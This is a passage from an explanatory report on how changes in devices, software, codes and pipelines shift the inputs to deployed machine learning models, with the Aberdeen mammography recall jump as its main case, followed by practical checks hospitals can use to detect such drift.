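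Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the damage using MIMIC-III, a research database of that hospital's intensive care patients. The public version disguises all dates to protect privacy, so earlier researchers had mixed the years together when they tested their models. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years. They used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays to predict whether each patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003 on, they tested models trained on all earlier years.

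They also tried a remedy in which clinical experts sorted the 181 codes into 68 concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both fed a single heart-rate column. The software converted the values in each group to a common unit and averaged them. The table compares the original codes with the grouped ones. The "largest drop" is the fall in AUC from the first test year to the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUC, original codes | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped |
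|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (combined decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network for sequences with gaps) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models that used the original codes deteriorated rapidly in 2008. In a second task, predicting stays of more than three days, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with the original codes and 0.03 with the grouped ones. Care practices and patients also changed over the decade, so the record system may not account for the whole drop. But grouping the codes removed most of the loss without correcting for new treatments or older patients, which suggests that the record system caused most of it.

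Retraining each year did not quickly restore the performance of most models that used the original codes, even when their training data included patients from the new system. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Recovery may have been slow because the old system's records still made up most of the training history.

Two automatic alternatives to expert grouping also gave disappointing results. Principal component analysis, which compresses the features into a smaller set of combinations, did worse than the original codes. Matching the codes' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. The expert groups, however, apply only to this database, so another hospital would have to build its own. They also merge measurements that a doctor might want to keep apart, such as glucose from a finger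 prick and glucose from a laboratory sample.

Shuffling the data across years had hidden much of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, it scored 0.86 on shuffled data and averaged 0.85 on future years.

### Moving a model in Bern

The University Hospital of Bern faced a similar change in 2024 with BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of approaching circulatory or respiratory failure. The hospital had data from more than 55,000 patients admitted between 2008 and 2019 to develop the model, but all of it predated the move to a new data management system.

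Noori and colleagues describe how the team handled the move. It first revised the mapping from the hospital's data fields to the model's variables. The circulatory part of BEACON expands 25 clinical variables into almost 600 features, so one wrong field would corrupt about 24 of them. The team then tested the model on past patients whose records it extracted from the new system. Finally, before starting a clinical trial, it briefly ran BEACON on live data without showing the alerts to staff. A silent run like this can reveal faults that a test on stored records would miss, such as results that arrive late. The account does not measure how much accuracy the hospital would have lost without these steps.

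The same department had run into this problem before. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), the study behind BEACON's circulatory model, excluded all admissions before 2008 because variable identifiers changed often in the first years after the hospital introduced its previous record system in 2005.

Even when codes are matched correctly, the records still depend on when staff choose to measure something. During the trial, BEACON's predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. The predicted risk fell even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. If so, a new hospital policy on how often to test blood would shift the model's inputs without any change in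 the patients, the laboratory or the software. The original developers had found only a minor effect of this kind, but their evaluation left out time points with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements, where the effect is strongest.

### Units, defaults and renamed categories

Data usually pass from a source to a model through a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects the data, cleans them and joins them into one dataset. Any of these programs can change a value's meaning. The table gives simple examples, all invented except the language code.

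| Change | Before | After | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Glucose of 90 (mg/dL) | Glucose of 5 (mmol/L) | A normal result looks dangerously low |
| Missing-value code | Days since last visit: blank | Days since last visit: −1 | A person who never came looks more recent than one who came today (0) |
| Default value | Unknown blood pressure becomes 0 | Unknown blood pressure becomes 120 | Gaps look like healthy readings |
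| Category name | Language "en-us" | Language "en-US" | A known language becomes an unknown one |

*Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) gives a language code as an example of a format that changed silently. A model typically represents a category as a set of columns, one for each value in the training data, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others. A new spelling matches none of them, so every column contains 0. Song and He also note that data suppliers add and remove whole columns over time.

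Default values need particular care because the pipeline inserts them on purpose. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a badly chosen default can unexpectedly change a model's predictions. Programs rarely stop when such problems occur. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, which presents a checking system used by hundreds of product teams at Google, lists as one difficulty that pipelines can "soldier on" when the data contain unexpected patterns.

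Large companies constantly have such faults. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Meta, where a single dataset can have tens of thousands of features, engineering bugs outside the model developers' control almost always corrupt some of them. For example, if the code that logs feedback in a phone app breaks, the features calculated from that feedback will be empty or −1 until an engineer repairs the code. Many of these faults are harmless, because accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature is corrupted.

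Frequent retraining can make a serious fault last longer. Meta retrains many models every few hours or days, but finding and repairing a bug often takes longer, so the next version of a model learns from broken values. The data set aside to check that version probably contain the same fault, so the model passes. When engineers repair the feature, the inputs change again, and the correct values differ from those the model was trained on.

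### Inputs that belong to another team

The people who maintain a model often don't control its inputs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls such an input an unstable data dependency. Another team may own the input and update it at any time. The input may also come from a second model, whose output changes whenever its developers retrain it.

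Improving the accuracy of a data source can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, and a model has learned that readings of 38.5 °C or more, which correspond to true temperatures of 38.0 °C or more, signal an infection. A technician then corrects the thermometer. Before the correction, a patient with a true temperature of 38.2 °C had a reading of 38.7 °C, and the model gave a warning. Now the reading is 38.2 °C, and the model gives no warning.

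Sculley and colleagues also describe a shop that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its database to ease the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it relies on. Sculley and colleagues recommend removing features that add little and keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the new version. However, the frozen copy can go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money.

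Changes far from a model can disrupt its inputs, as happened in an outage at Cloudflare, a company that routes traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a model to score each web request for signs that it comes from an automated program, or bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, and a database query rebuilds the file every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the database's access permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows. The list grew from about 60 features to more than 200, which exceeded a fixed limit and caused the outage.

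The new version of the company's routing software crashed, and visitors to sites that used it saw error pages. The old version produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after it first affected customers, but the engineers initially suspected an attack, and it took them about three hours to restore a correct file. The gradual rollout of the permissions caused part of the confusion. For a while, each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

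### Replaced satellites

Earth observation depends on equipment, as radiology does. Operators retire satellites and launch new ones with different sensors. *Changing Modalities* (Zhou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adapt an existing model using unlabelled images from the new sensor. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) measured what can happen without adaptation. The researchers trained a network to recognise clouds in existing satellite datasets, then applied it to images from another satellite, Kanyini. Compared with held-out images from the original datasets, accuracy in classifying image tiles fell by 48.2% and the false-positive rate rose by 54.2%. Accuracy in outlining clouds fell by 36.2%.

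The researchers attribute the gap to differences in calibration, noise and the exact wavelengths that each sensor registers, which change the brightness measured for the same surface. But Kanyini also photographed different scenes, so the sensor may not be responsible for the whole loss.

*From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) controls for this better. The researchers trained crop-mapping models on Landsat 8 images and tested them on Landsat 7 images of the same fields from the same year. At all three sites, these models did worse than models trained on Landsat 7 images. Image preparation affected the result more than model type did. Landsat 7 also has a broken scanning part that leaves gaps in its images, so the comparison involves a damaged instrument as well as an older one.

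A satellite's data can change while the satellite stays in service. In January 2022, the European Space Agency added a constant to the pixel values of its Sentinel-2 images so that the files could store negative reflectances. *EO-VAE* (2026) found a mismatch between images from before and after the change in a public training dataset whose creators had reported removing the constant. Values around −1,000 were concentrated in the later images. Correcting them made no statistically significant difference to the results of the network the paper studied. The network may have learned to tolerate both kinds of image because the dataset contained both, so a model trained only on the earlier images would be a harder test.

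Several companies redistribute Sentinel images, and *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) warns that their processing may differ from that of the original provider. A team can therefore introduce drift by training a model on one supplier's images and then mapping a continent with another's.

### Weather models and their starting point

A weather model starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that a forecasting centre calculates from observations and a physical simulation. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a record of past weather going back to 1940. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) explains that ERA5 is attractive because a single version of the simulation produced all of it, whereas forecasting centres periodically update the systems that produce their daily analyses. A model trained on ERA5 must start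 its real forecasts from those daily analyses.

The same European centre produces ERA5 and the current daily analysis, but the two now differ substantially. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ERA5 comes from version 41r2 of the centre's forecasting system, with a resolution of about 31 km, and the daily analysis comes from version 50r1, at about 9 km. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) adds that small initial differences may grow, because the AI model uses each forecast as the input for the next one.

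Further training on the daily analyses is the obvious remedy, but the results are mixed. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports success with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. When forecasts started from Canadian analyses, the training significantly reduced the error in geopotential, a measure related to the height of pressure surfaces, at every level of the atmosphere. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that further training a rainfall model on American analyses made its forecasts slightly worse. The developers suspect that the model learned errors from the analyses, but they do not settle on one cause.

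Adaptation also makes a model dependent on its new source. The developers of AIFS-SUBS trained one version partly on the European centre's daily analyses and a second on ERA5 alone to avoid that dependence. The next upgrade of the daily analysis could again leave the first version with inputs that differ from its training data.

### Documents and language models

Systems built on language models take in documents, retrieved passages and the output of software tools, all of which can change format or content. Published measurements of the resulting drift are scarce. Noori and colleagues followed one system for 89 days at the University of California San Diego. It used a language model to answer questions about patients' notes for a report on the quality of sepsis care. They saw no sign of data shift from month to month, but the study covered only 60 patients, and they acknowledge that it was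 short.

Repeated runs on the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but agreement fell to 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from free text. Because the model's answers vary this much on unchanged notes, a small effect from a new document format would be hard to detect.

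## Why such changes go unnoticed

Monitoring software alerted Clalit that its new blood-test kit had changed a model's inputs. Many hospitals have no such monitoring, and a study of breast screening in Aberdeen shows that a large change can go unnoticed without it.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial AI product on past mammograms from NHS Grampian, the public health service for the Aberdeen region. The images came from 55,916 routine screens between April 2016 and March 2019. Five X-ray units of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, produced all the images, and the researchers initially knew of no differences between the units.

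The product, Mia version 2.0.1 from Kheiron Medical Technologies, turns the four images from a screening into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, Mia recommends recalling the woman for further examination. Nobody updated Mia during the study. Its recalls were hypothetical because human readers had already decided every case. The images are now seven to ten years old, and the same service has since tried a newer version of Mia, so the figures don't describe the current product.

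### A threshold set on other machines

At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the human readers had recalled 5.0%. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, but its specificity was only 52.7%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it usually scored women with cancer higher than women without it, but the threshold was too low for these images.

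Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic. But the Hologic machine it had used for calibration was an older model, the Lorad Selenia, and nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions. A dataset can contain many images from one of a manufacturer's models and few from another. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a UK image collection in which 18,431 of the 28,655 Hologic examinations came from a single software configuration of the Lorad Selenia. Only 712 came from the Selenia Dimensions with software version 1.7, and 1,015 with version 1.8.

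A later product from another company, Google, had trouble with the same two machines. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on mammograms from five English screening services. It recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the Selenia Dimensions.

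### A jump on four different dates

To find a better threshold for Aberdeen, the researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose next screening, three years later, was also clear. Kheiron returned a threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted each X-ray unit's monthly recall rate at this threshold, four of the five units showed a sudden jump, at different times. The explanation was in the image headers, which showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth unit, a mobile one, kept the old software throughout.

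| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

An increase in cancer can't account for the jump, because the rate of cancers found by screening fell from 8.4 per 1,000 screens before the upgrades (384 in 45,660) to 6.4 per 1,000 after them (66 in 10,256). A change in the population would also be unlikely to reach each unit in the month of its upgrade. The upgrade contained several enhancements that may affect the images, but the researchers did not establish which part of it was responsible.

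The upgrade also can't explain why the preset threshold of 0.1117 had failed. Even if Mia had recalled all 10,256 women whose images came from upgraded units, it would still have recalled 16,415 of the other 45,660, or 36%. The threshold was therefore far too low for this machine model even with the old software.

### One threshold for each software version

Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from software 1.7 and 0.4319 for images from 1.8. Because the upgraded units had imaged few cancers that could be used for calibration, the researchers supplied 35 more from one of those units. The table shows the results on the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration. Screening had found 303 cancers among them.

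| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. But the 13.0% recall rate is still high, since the UK standard for two human readers with arbitration is below 9%.

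The study covers one product at one centre, with mostly white patients. Pandemic delays left the review of cancers found between screening rounds unfinished. Nobody had independently checked whether the two thresholds would suit the same machine and software in another hospital. Even in Aberdeen, the recall rate with the new thresholds varied from 11.9% to 15.5% between units, although the researchers caution that the study was too small to compare them reliably.

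### Images that look normal to people

A mammography unit's software prepares images for human eyes, and a human reader may cope easily with a change that greatly shifts a model's scores. In Aberdeen, the first reader's recall rate and accuracy hardly changed after the upgrade, so the readers' results gave no warning. The estimate of their sensitivity after the upgrade is imprecise, because it is based on 66 cancers and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

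*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) states that the Aberdeen upgrade altered the sharpness of the images in a way that was "hardly visible to the human eye". This is plausible, but the original paper contains no such description. The audit also links the increase to software version 1.10.0.412 and puts it at about fourfold, whereas the original reports versions 1.7 and 1.8 and an increase of about threefold. The readers' steady results are firmer evidence that the change was hard to see.

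### Valid scores from unfamiliar images

AI products refuse some inputs. Google's mammography model rejects images smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or additional views, and women with breast implants. In Aberdeen, the researchers removed 3.9% of the screens, following Kheiron's advice on exclusions. But these rules concern the format of an examination and the type of patient, so a complete set of four images from an upgraded unit satisfies them even if its contrast or sharpness is new to the model.

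Mia still returns an ordinary score when the imaging software changes. With the recalibrated thresholds, a score of 0.35 leads to a recall if the image comes from software version 1.7 but not if it comes from 1.8. A radiologist who sees only the score can't tell which threshold applies. The score measures how suspicious the model rates the image, and Mia had no second output to show how closely the image resembled those it was calibrated on.

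### A good AUC and late diagnoses

A hospital that judged Mia by its AUC would have seen little wrong. But the AUC of 0.95 covers all 55,916 screens, and de Vries and colleagues don't give separate values for the two software versions. It shows that the ranking held up on an unfamiliar machine model, but not that the upgrade left the ranking unchanged. Kelly and colleagues compare performance over time more clearly. When they ran Google's model at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on older images, but a threshold chosen on data from around 2016 led to too many women being recalled. An update can also lower the AUC, as the ultrasound update that Cai and colleagues studied did for one model.

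Nobody can calculate an AUC, a sensitivity or a specificity without knowing who had cancer. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis isn't available when the model analyses the image. Confirming that a woman did not have cancer takes much longer. UK screening invites women every three years, so Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to establish the true outcomes in their older data. A hospital that waited as long would measure its model's performance more than three years after the images were taken.

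Cancer is also rare among the women screened. In one month of the Aberdeen study, only 332 screens came from software 1.8. At the service's average of 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, those would include two or three cancers, too few to reveal any plausible change in sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, and the whole Aberdeen service found about 150 a year.

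### Upgrades spread over time

The Aberdeen units received their new software at different times, so a recall rate for the whole service would have combined results from both versions and climbed in several smaller steps, which are easier to mistake for ordinary variation. The staggered dates helped the researchers once they had separated the units, because four jumps that each match an upgrade are much better evidence than one.

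It is normal for mammography systems of the same model to run different software versions at the same time. Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 systems across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024, and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each of the seven models. They also followed 26 Hologic systems that one medical physics department tested between 2011 and 2024, and found two to six versions in use at once. One release of version 1.8 was still running after ten years, while other releases disappeared after one or two years.

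### Upgrades outside the developer's control

A screening service and its equipment supplier can upgrade an X-ray unit without involving the company that made the AI model. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Kheiron, describe updates to image processing as largely outside AI developers' control. They simulated such an update by sharpening mammograms from a chosen date, and the balance between their model's sensitivity and specificity shifted immediately. In Aberdeen, Mia had not changed, so a log of its versions would have contained no sign of the problem.

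People who know about an upgrade may have no reason to connect it with the model. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, manufacturers' notes on new versions are not always comprehensive. The changes that Hologic has listed include a higher dose for small breasts and an optional adjustment to the appearance of the skin line. Nobody can tell from such a list whether a given model's scores will change. Medical physicists routinely test many aspects of image quality but generally do little testing of image processing. Hospitals cannot always reverse an upgrade that harms the model's performance.

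If a model's users don't monitor it, its supplier doesn't necessarily do so either. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, whose suppliers varied in how much they helped with monitoring. One radiologist had received no suggestions. Most of those interviewed thought that hospital and supplier should share responsibility, but unless the two agree who does what, each can end up waiting for the other.

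The Aberdeen team acted on its finding by pausing all hardware and software changes to the mammography units for its next study, GEMINI, in 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). A hospital can do this for a few months, but it can't postpone upgrades indefinitely.

### Gaps in the image headers

In Aberdeen, the headers contained the decisive fact, the software version, but the researchers checked them only after recalls had jumped. In other cases, the header may not show what changed. In the CT example described earlier, one field had the same value for two different reconstruction methods.

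In mammography headers, manufacturers store their processing settings in different fields, often as a string of letters and numbers with no published key, and some entries are missing or wrong. The software version also does not fully determine how an image looks. Mackenzie and colleagues compared two Siemens units that both ran version VB41A but had different processing settings, one of them apparently customised for its screening centre. The two units' images of the same test object differed noticeably in contrast. Checking for new version numbers would not have revealed this difference.

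### Recall rates plotted by device

Even so, the Aberdeen jump was not hard to detect. At the highest monthly recall rate under software 1.7, 13.2%, a month with 332 screens would produce about 44 recalls, and chance would seldom add more than 12. In the month when 332 screens came from software 1.8, there were 79 recalls. Someone who plotted Mia's recalls by unit would have seen the problem within weeks, without needing any diagnoses or knowing about the upgrade.

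But few people make such a plot. Ten of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were not monitoring AI, often because their projects were still at an early stage. Those who had checked a model had mostly compared its results with radiology reports by hand, and few had monitored inputs or scores statistically. The most common complaint was lack of time. All 16 had experience of AI or a known interest in it, so ordinary departments may well monitor less.

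A Swiss screening programme and its radiologists similarly did not know that a third product, iCAD's ProFound AI, scored mammograms from different machines differently. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) analysed its scores, which range from 0 to 100, for 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. A single threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but 5.0% of the Philips ones. Age, breast density and medical history did not explain the gap, which is obvious in a chart of the scores for each machine.

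The Swiss scores were too low on the Philips machines, which is probably harder to notice than the excess recalls in Aberdeen. Staff soon notice the extra work if a model recalls three times as many women, but unusually few recalls may look like good performance. The Philips machines took a quarter of the Swiss mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the single threshold missed. Radiologists had found those cancers, so human readers again coped with images that the model scored badly.

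In London, Kelly and colleagues used simple counts to decide that a threshold needed changing, without waiting for outcomes. After about two weeks, the Google model's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader's was 3.8% and 5.3%. Such figures are noisy, partly because the women attending varied considerably from week to week. The human readers had also become more specific since the period that supplied the original threshold, so a human recall rate is a useful comparison but can itself drift.

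Counts are much less informative when the change is small. In GEMINI, Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier Aberdeen study. The X-ray units had been updated to software version 1.10 between the two studies. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before GEMINI began, but time and governance constraints prevented it, and the team used thresholds derived from the older images. The GEMINI paper suggests natural variation or the new machine software as possible causes of the higher recall rate. Sampling chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with more than 10,000 women in each study. But Mia had also changed from version 2 to version 3, and routine screening was finding more cancer, 9.7 cases per 1,000 women instead of 8.0, so the recall rate isn't enough to identify the cause.

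## Recording the tested conditions and checking each input against them

The Aberdeen researchers discovered the software upgrades only after Mia's recall rate had jumped. To prepare for such changes before it starts using a model, a hospital needs a written record of the tested conditions, a test on its own devices, stored data for later comparison, and advance notice of upgrades. Automatic checks on each input can then find some of the unannounced changes.

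### A record of the tested conditions

The record should cover everything between the patient and the model that could alter an input. The table lists typical entries for a model that reads CT scans and one that uses blood results.

| What to record | CT model | Blood-result model |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Make, model and serial number of each scanner | Analyser and test kit |
| Software | Versions on the scanner and on any workstation that reworks the images | Versions of the laboratory and record systems |
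| Protocol | Slice thickness, kernel, dose | Codes for each test, usual time between tests |
| Values | Hounsfield units, with air near −1,000 | Unit, possible range, code for a missing result |
| Preprocessing | Resizing method, library versions | Unit conversions, default values |
| Patients | Ages, reasons for the scan, share with the disease | The same |

Recording only the manufacturer's name is not specific enough. Kheiron had tested Mia on Hologic images, but not on images from the Hologic model that Aberdeen used. Companies and regulators often list supported equipment by make. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* covers eight AI products whose makers applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again after changing them. The maker of one, a breast-cancer detector called Transpara, obtained clearance in 2018, then again in 2019 to add Fujifilm's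 mammography machines. iCAD added Siemens machines for three-dimensional mammography to another, ProFound. The Swiss screening programme found with ProFound that images from a supported make do not necessarily get comparable scores.

It also helps to record how many cases were tested for each combination of device and software, since a dozen images from a new version are too few to test it properly. For the preprocessing code, a version number may not be enough, because someone can edit a settings file without updating the number. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes whenever the file does.

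The record can be wrong. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models. Each model needs a label stating its intended use, eligible patients and known failures before clinicians can see its results. The team audited the labels and files and found one label that listed the wrong type of imaging and several models with missing parameter files. None of the affected models had reached clinical use.

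### A test on every local device

In a local acceptance test, a hospital runs the model on its own past cases with known answers and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, puts this test before a limited trial and full deployment.

Test cases should come from every device in use, with separate results for each. Suppose a hospital has five equally busy scanners and requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. If the model finds 92% of positive cases on four scanners and 62% on the fifth, the average is 86% and the model passes.

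Separate results for each scanner require many cases, and positive cases are scarce. If the model finds 18 of 20 positive cases from one scanner, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%. A test that small can detect a gross failure but not a moderate one. The share of cases the model flags is much easier to measure because it doesn't require diagnoses. If the model flags 10% of 400 consecutive cases from one scanner, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Measuring this share in an acceptance test would have exposed the problem with Mia's preset threshold in Aberdeen within a few dozen cases, because the threshold flagged nearly half the women.

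Testing on past cases doesn't show whether the model works with live data, so a silent run, like the one in Bern, is a useful last step. Kadoury and colleagues' platform also runs a new model silently before clinicians see its results.

### Stored cases

One of the two collections worth keeping from the acceptance test is the reference set, a sample of inputs from the tested conditions with their headers and scores. The hospital can later compare new inputs with this sample. It should cover each device and a period long enough to include ordinary week-to-week variation.

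To check its computers, the hospital stores a smaller fixed set of input files with the model's exact outputs, then reruns the files whenever someone changes the computing pipeline. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* recommends drawing these cases from the original acceptance data and rerunning them even after downtime or a change of computing hardware. *Quality assurance*, a paper on radiotherapy planning software, requires the stored case to reproduce the earlier results in every respect, except for a known effect of an upgrade. A physicist must approve any such effect, and the new results then become the baseline.

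For neural networks, a small tolerance is usually necessary, because a different graphics card can alter the last digits of a score. A hospital might accept differences below 0.0001 as long as no decision changes. *EASE*, which describes a program for measuring slow-growing brain tumours, gives a protocol for larger differences. The team processes 20 reference scans after every update. If the outlines are unchanged, the update can go into use. Otherwise the team repeats the manual assessment, and the quality must be at least as good as before. A separate rule covers any tumour whose measured volume changes by more than 25%, because a change caused by the software could be mistaken for growth or shrinkage.

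*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind at a cancer centre in Houston. The model, part of the RayStation planning software, outlines healthy organs on CT scans so that doctors can limit the radiation those organs receive. When the centre upgraded RayStation in June 2025, the researchers ran the new version on 75 patients' scans from their original tests and compared both versions' outlines with those that doctors had approved. The outlines of most organs changed little, but in one of 18 chest patients the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall.

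That failure is a reason to check each stored case as well as the averages. The jawbone results are a reason to retest even organs whose models the supplier hasn't changed. The paper lists eight organ models that the upgrade replaced, and the jawbone model is not among them. Yet the average overlap between the software's jawbone outlines and the doctors' rose from 0.87 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. A hospital that tested only the eight listed organs would have missed this improvement.

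A small fixed set of cases can miss rare faults. If an update spoils the result for 5% of patients, the chance that 20 random cases include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

### Phantoms and paired scans

Stored cases can't reveal a scanner change, however many there are. The path from a patient to a result has three steps:

result = m(c(a(z)))

Here z is the patient's anatomy, a is the acquisition that turns it into a file, c is the computing pipeline, and m is the model. A stored case is a saved value of a(z), so rerunning it tests c and m but not a. The file came from the old scanner, and changes to the new one don't affect it. In Aberdeen, Mia would have reproduced every stored score the day after each upgrade.

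To test the acquisition, someone has to rescan a known object, called a phantom. A phantom's structure doesn't change between scans, so a difference between two scans of it comes from the equipment, the settings or chance. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, scanned one phantom on 13 CT scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss centres. They used five radiation doses and reconstructed each scan by at least two methods. They also repeated nearly every scan ten times with identical settings, which makes it possible to separate a scanner's effect from chance variation.

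The phantom was made of paper printed with iodine ink to reproduce a real patient's CT scan. Its liver section contains two cysts, a metastasis, a benign growth of blood vessels and two regions of normal tissue, so researchers can test whether a program still classifies the tissues correctly. Amirian and colleagues concentrated on the liver because the material cannot appear less dense than paper and so cannot realistically reproduce air-filled lungs. Most phantoms are simpler and look nothing like a patient, so a diagnostic model's score on them may be meaningless. These simpler phantoms are more useful for measuring noise, sharpness and brightness before and after an upgrade.

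Phantom tests also take staff time. *Quality assurance of an established online adaptive radiotherapy program* estimates that, after a software upgrade, comparing organ outlines on a phantom takes two hours and checking that the software settings are unchanged takes half an hour.

A paired scan tests a model more directly, because the same patient is scanned under both the old and the new conditions. It also needs far fewer cases than a comparison of different patients. Suppose the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between patients, but the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05/√25 = 0.01. Comparing separate groups with the same precision would take 800 patients per scanner, because 0.20 × √(2/800) = 0.01.

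Some pairs require nothing more from the patient. A laboratory can put a glass slide through two slide scanners, and CT software can process the same raw measurements with two kernels. A second CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation. But even for a change of CT software, the hospital has to save raw measurements and process them with both versions while the old one is still available.

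### Notice of upgrades

Advance notice of a software update matters because the hospital may be unable to produce images with the old version once an engineer has installed the new one. With a week's notice, staff can scan the phantom, save raw measurements and check that the reference set contains enough recent cases.

Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, advise hospitals to agree with AI suppliers on how they will announce new versions of a model. Such an agreement doesn't cover scanner upgrades. The scanner's manufacturer, the hospital's engineers and the medical physicists know about these, and someone has to ask them to inform the people responsible for the model. A clause in the maintenance contract is one way to do this. Hospitals should also ask laboratories and database administrators to report changes, as the new test kit at Clalit and the change of permissions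 at Cloudflare show.

The hospital should rerun the acceptance test after any upgrade that could affect the inputs, even if the release notes look harmless. If it has several similar units, it can upgrade one first and use the others as a comparison, as happened by accident in Aberdeen. Coombs and colleagues expect monitoring to take staff time mainly around a model's introduction, scanner upgrades and new model versions. But a large hospital may have dozens of scanners and models, and each scanner upgrade affects every model that uses that scanner.

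### Rules for header values

A program can compare the header of each arriving image with a list of allowed values before the model runs. This takes little computing time because the program reads a few fields and doesn't analyse the pixels.

Kadoury and colleagues report how often such a rule took effect at the Montreal Heart Institute. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs for three models that read coronary angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. It rejected 92 of them (15.2%) because the examination contained no series of the required kind. The models did not process those images, and clinicians saw a stated reason instead of a blank space, which a doctor could mistake for a normal result.

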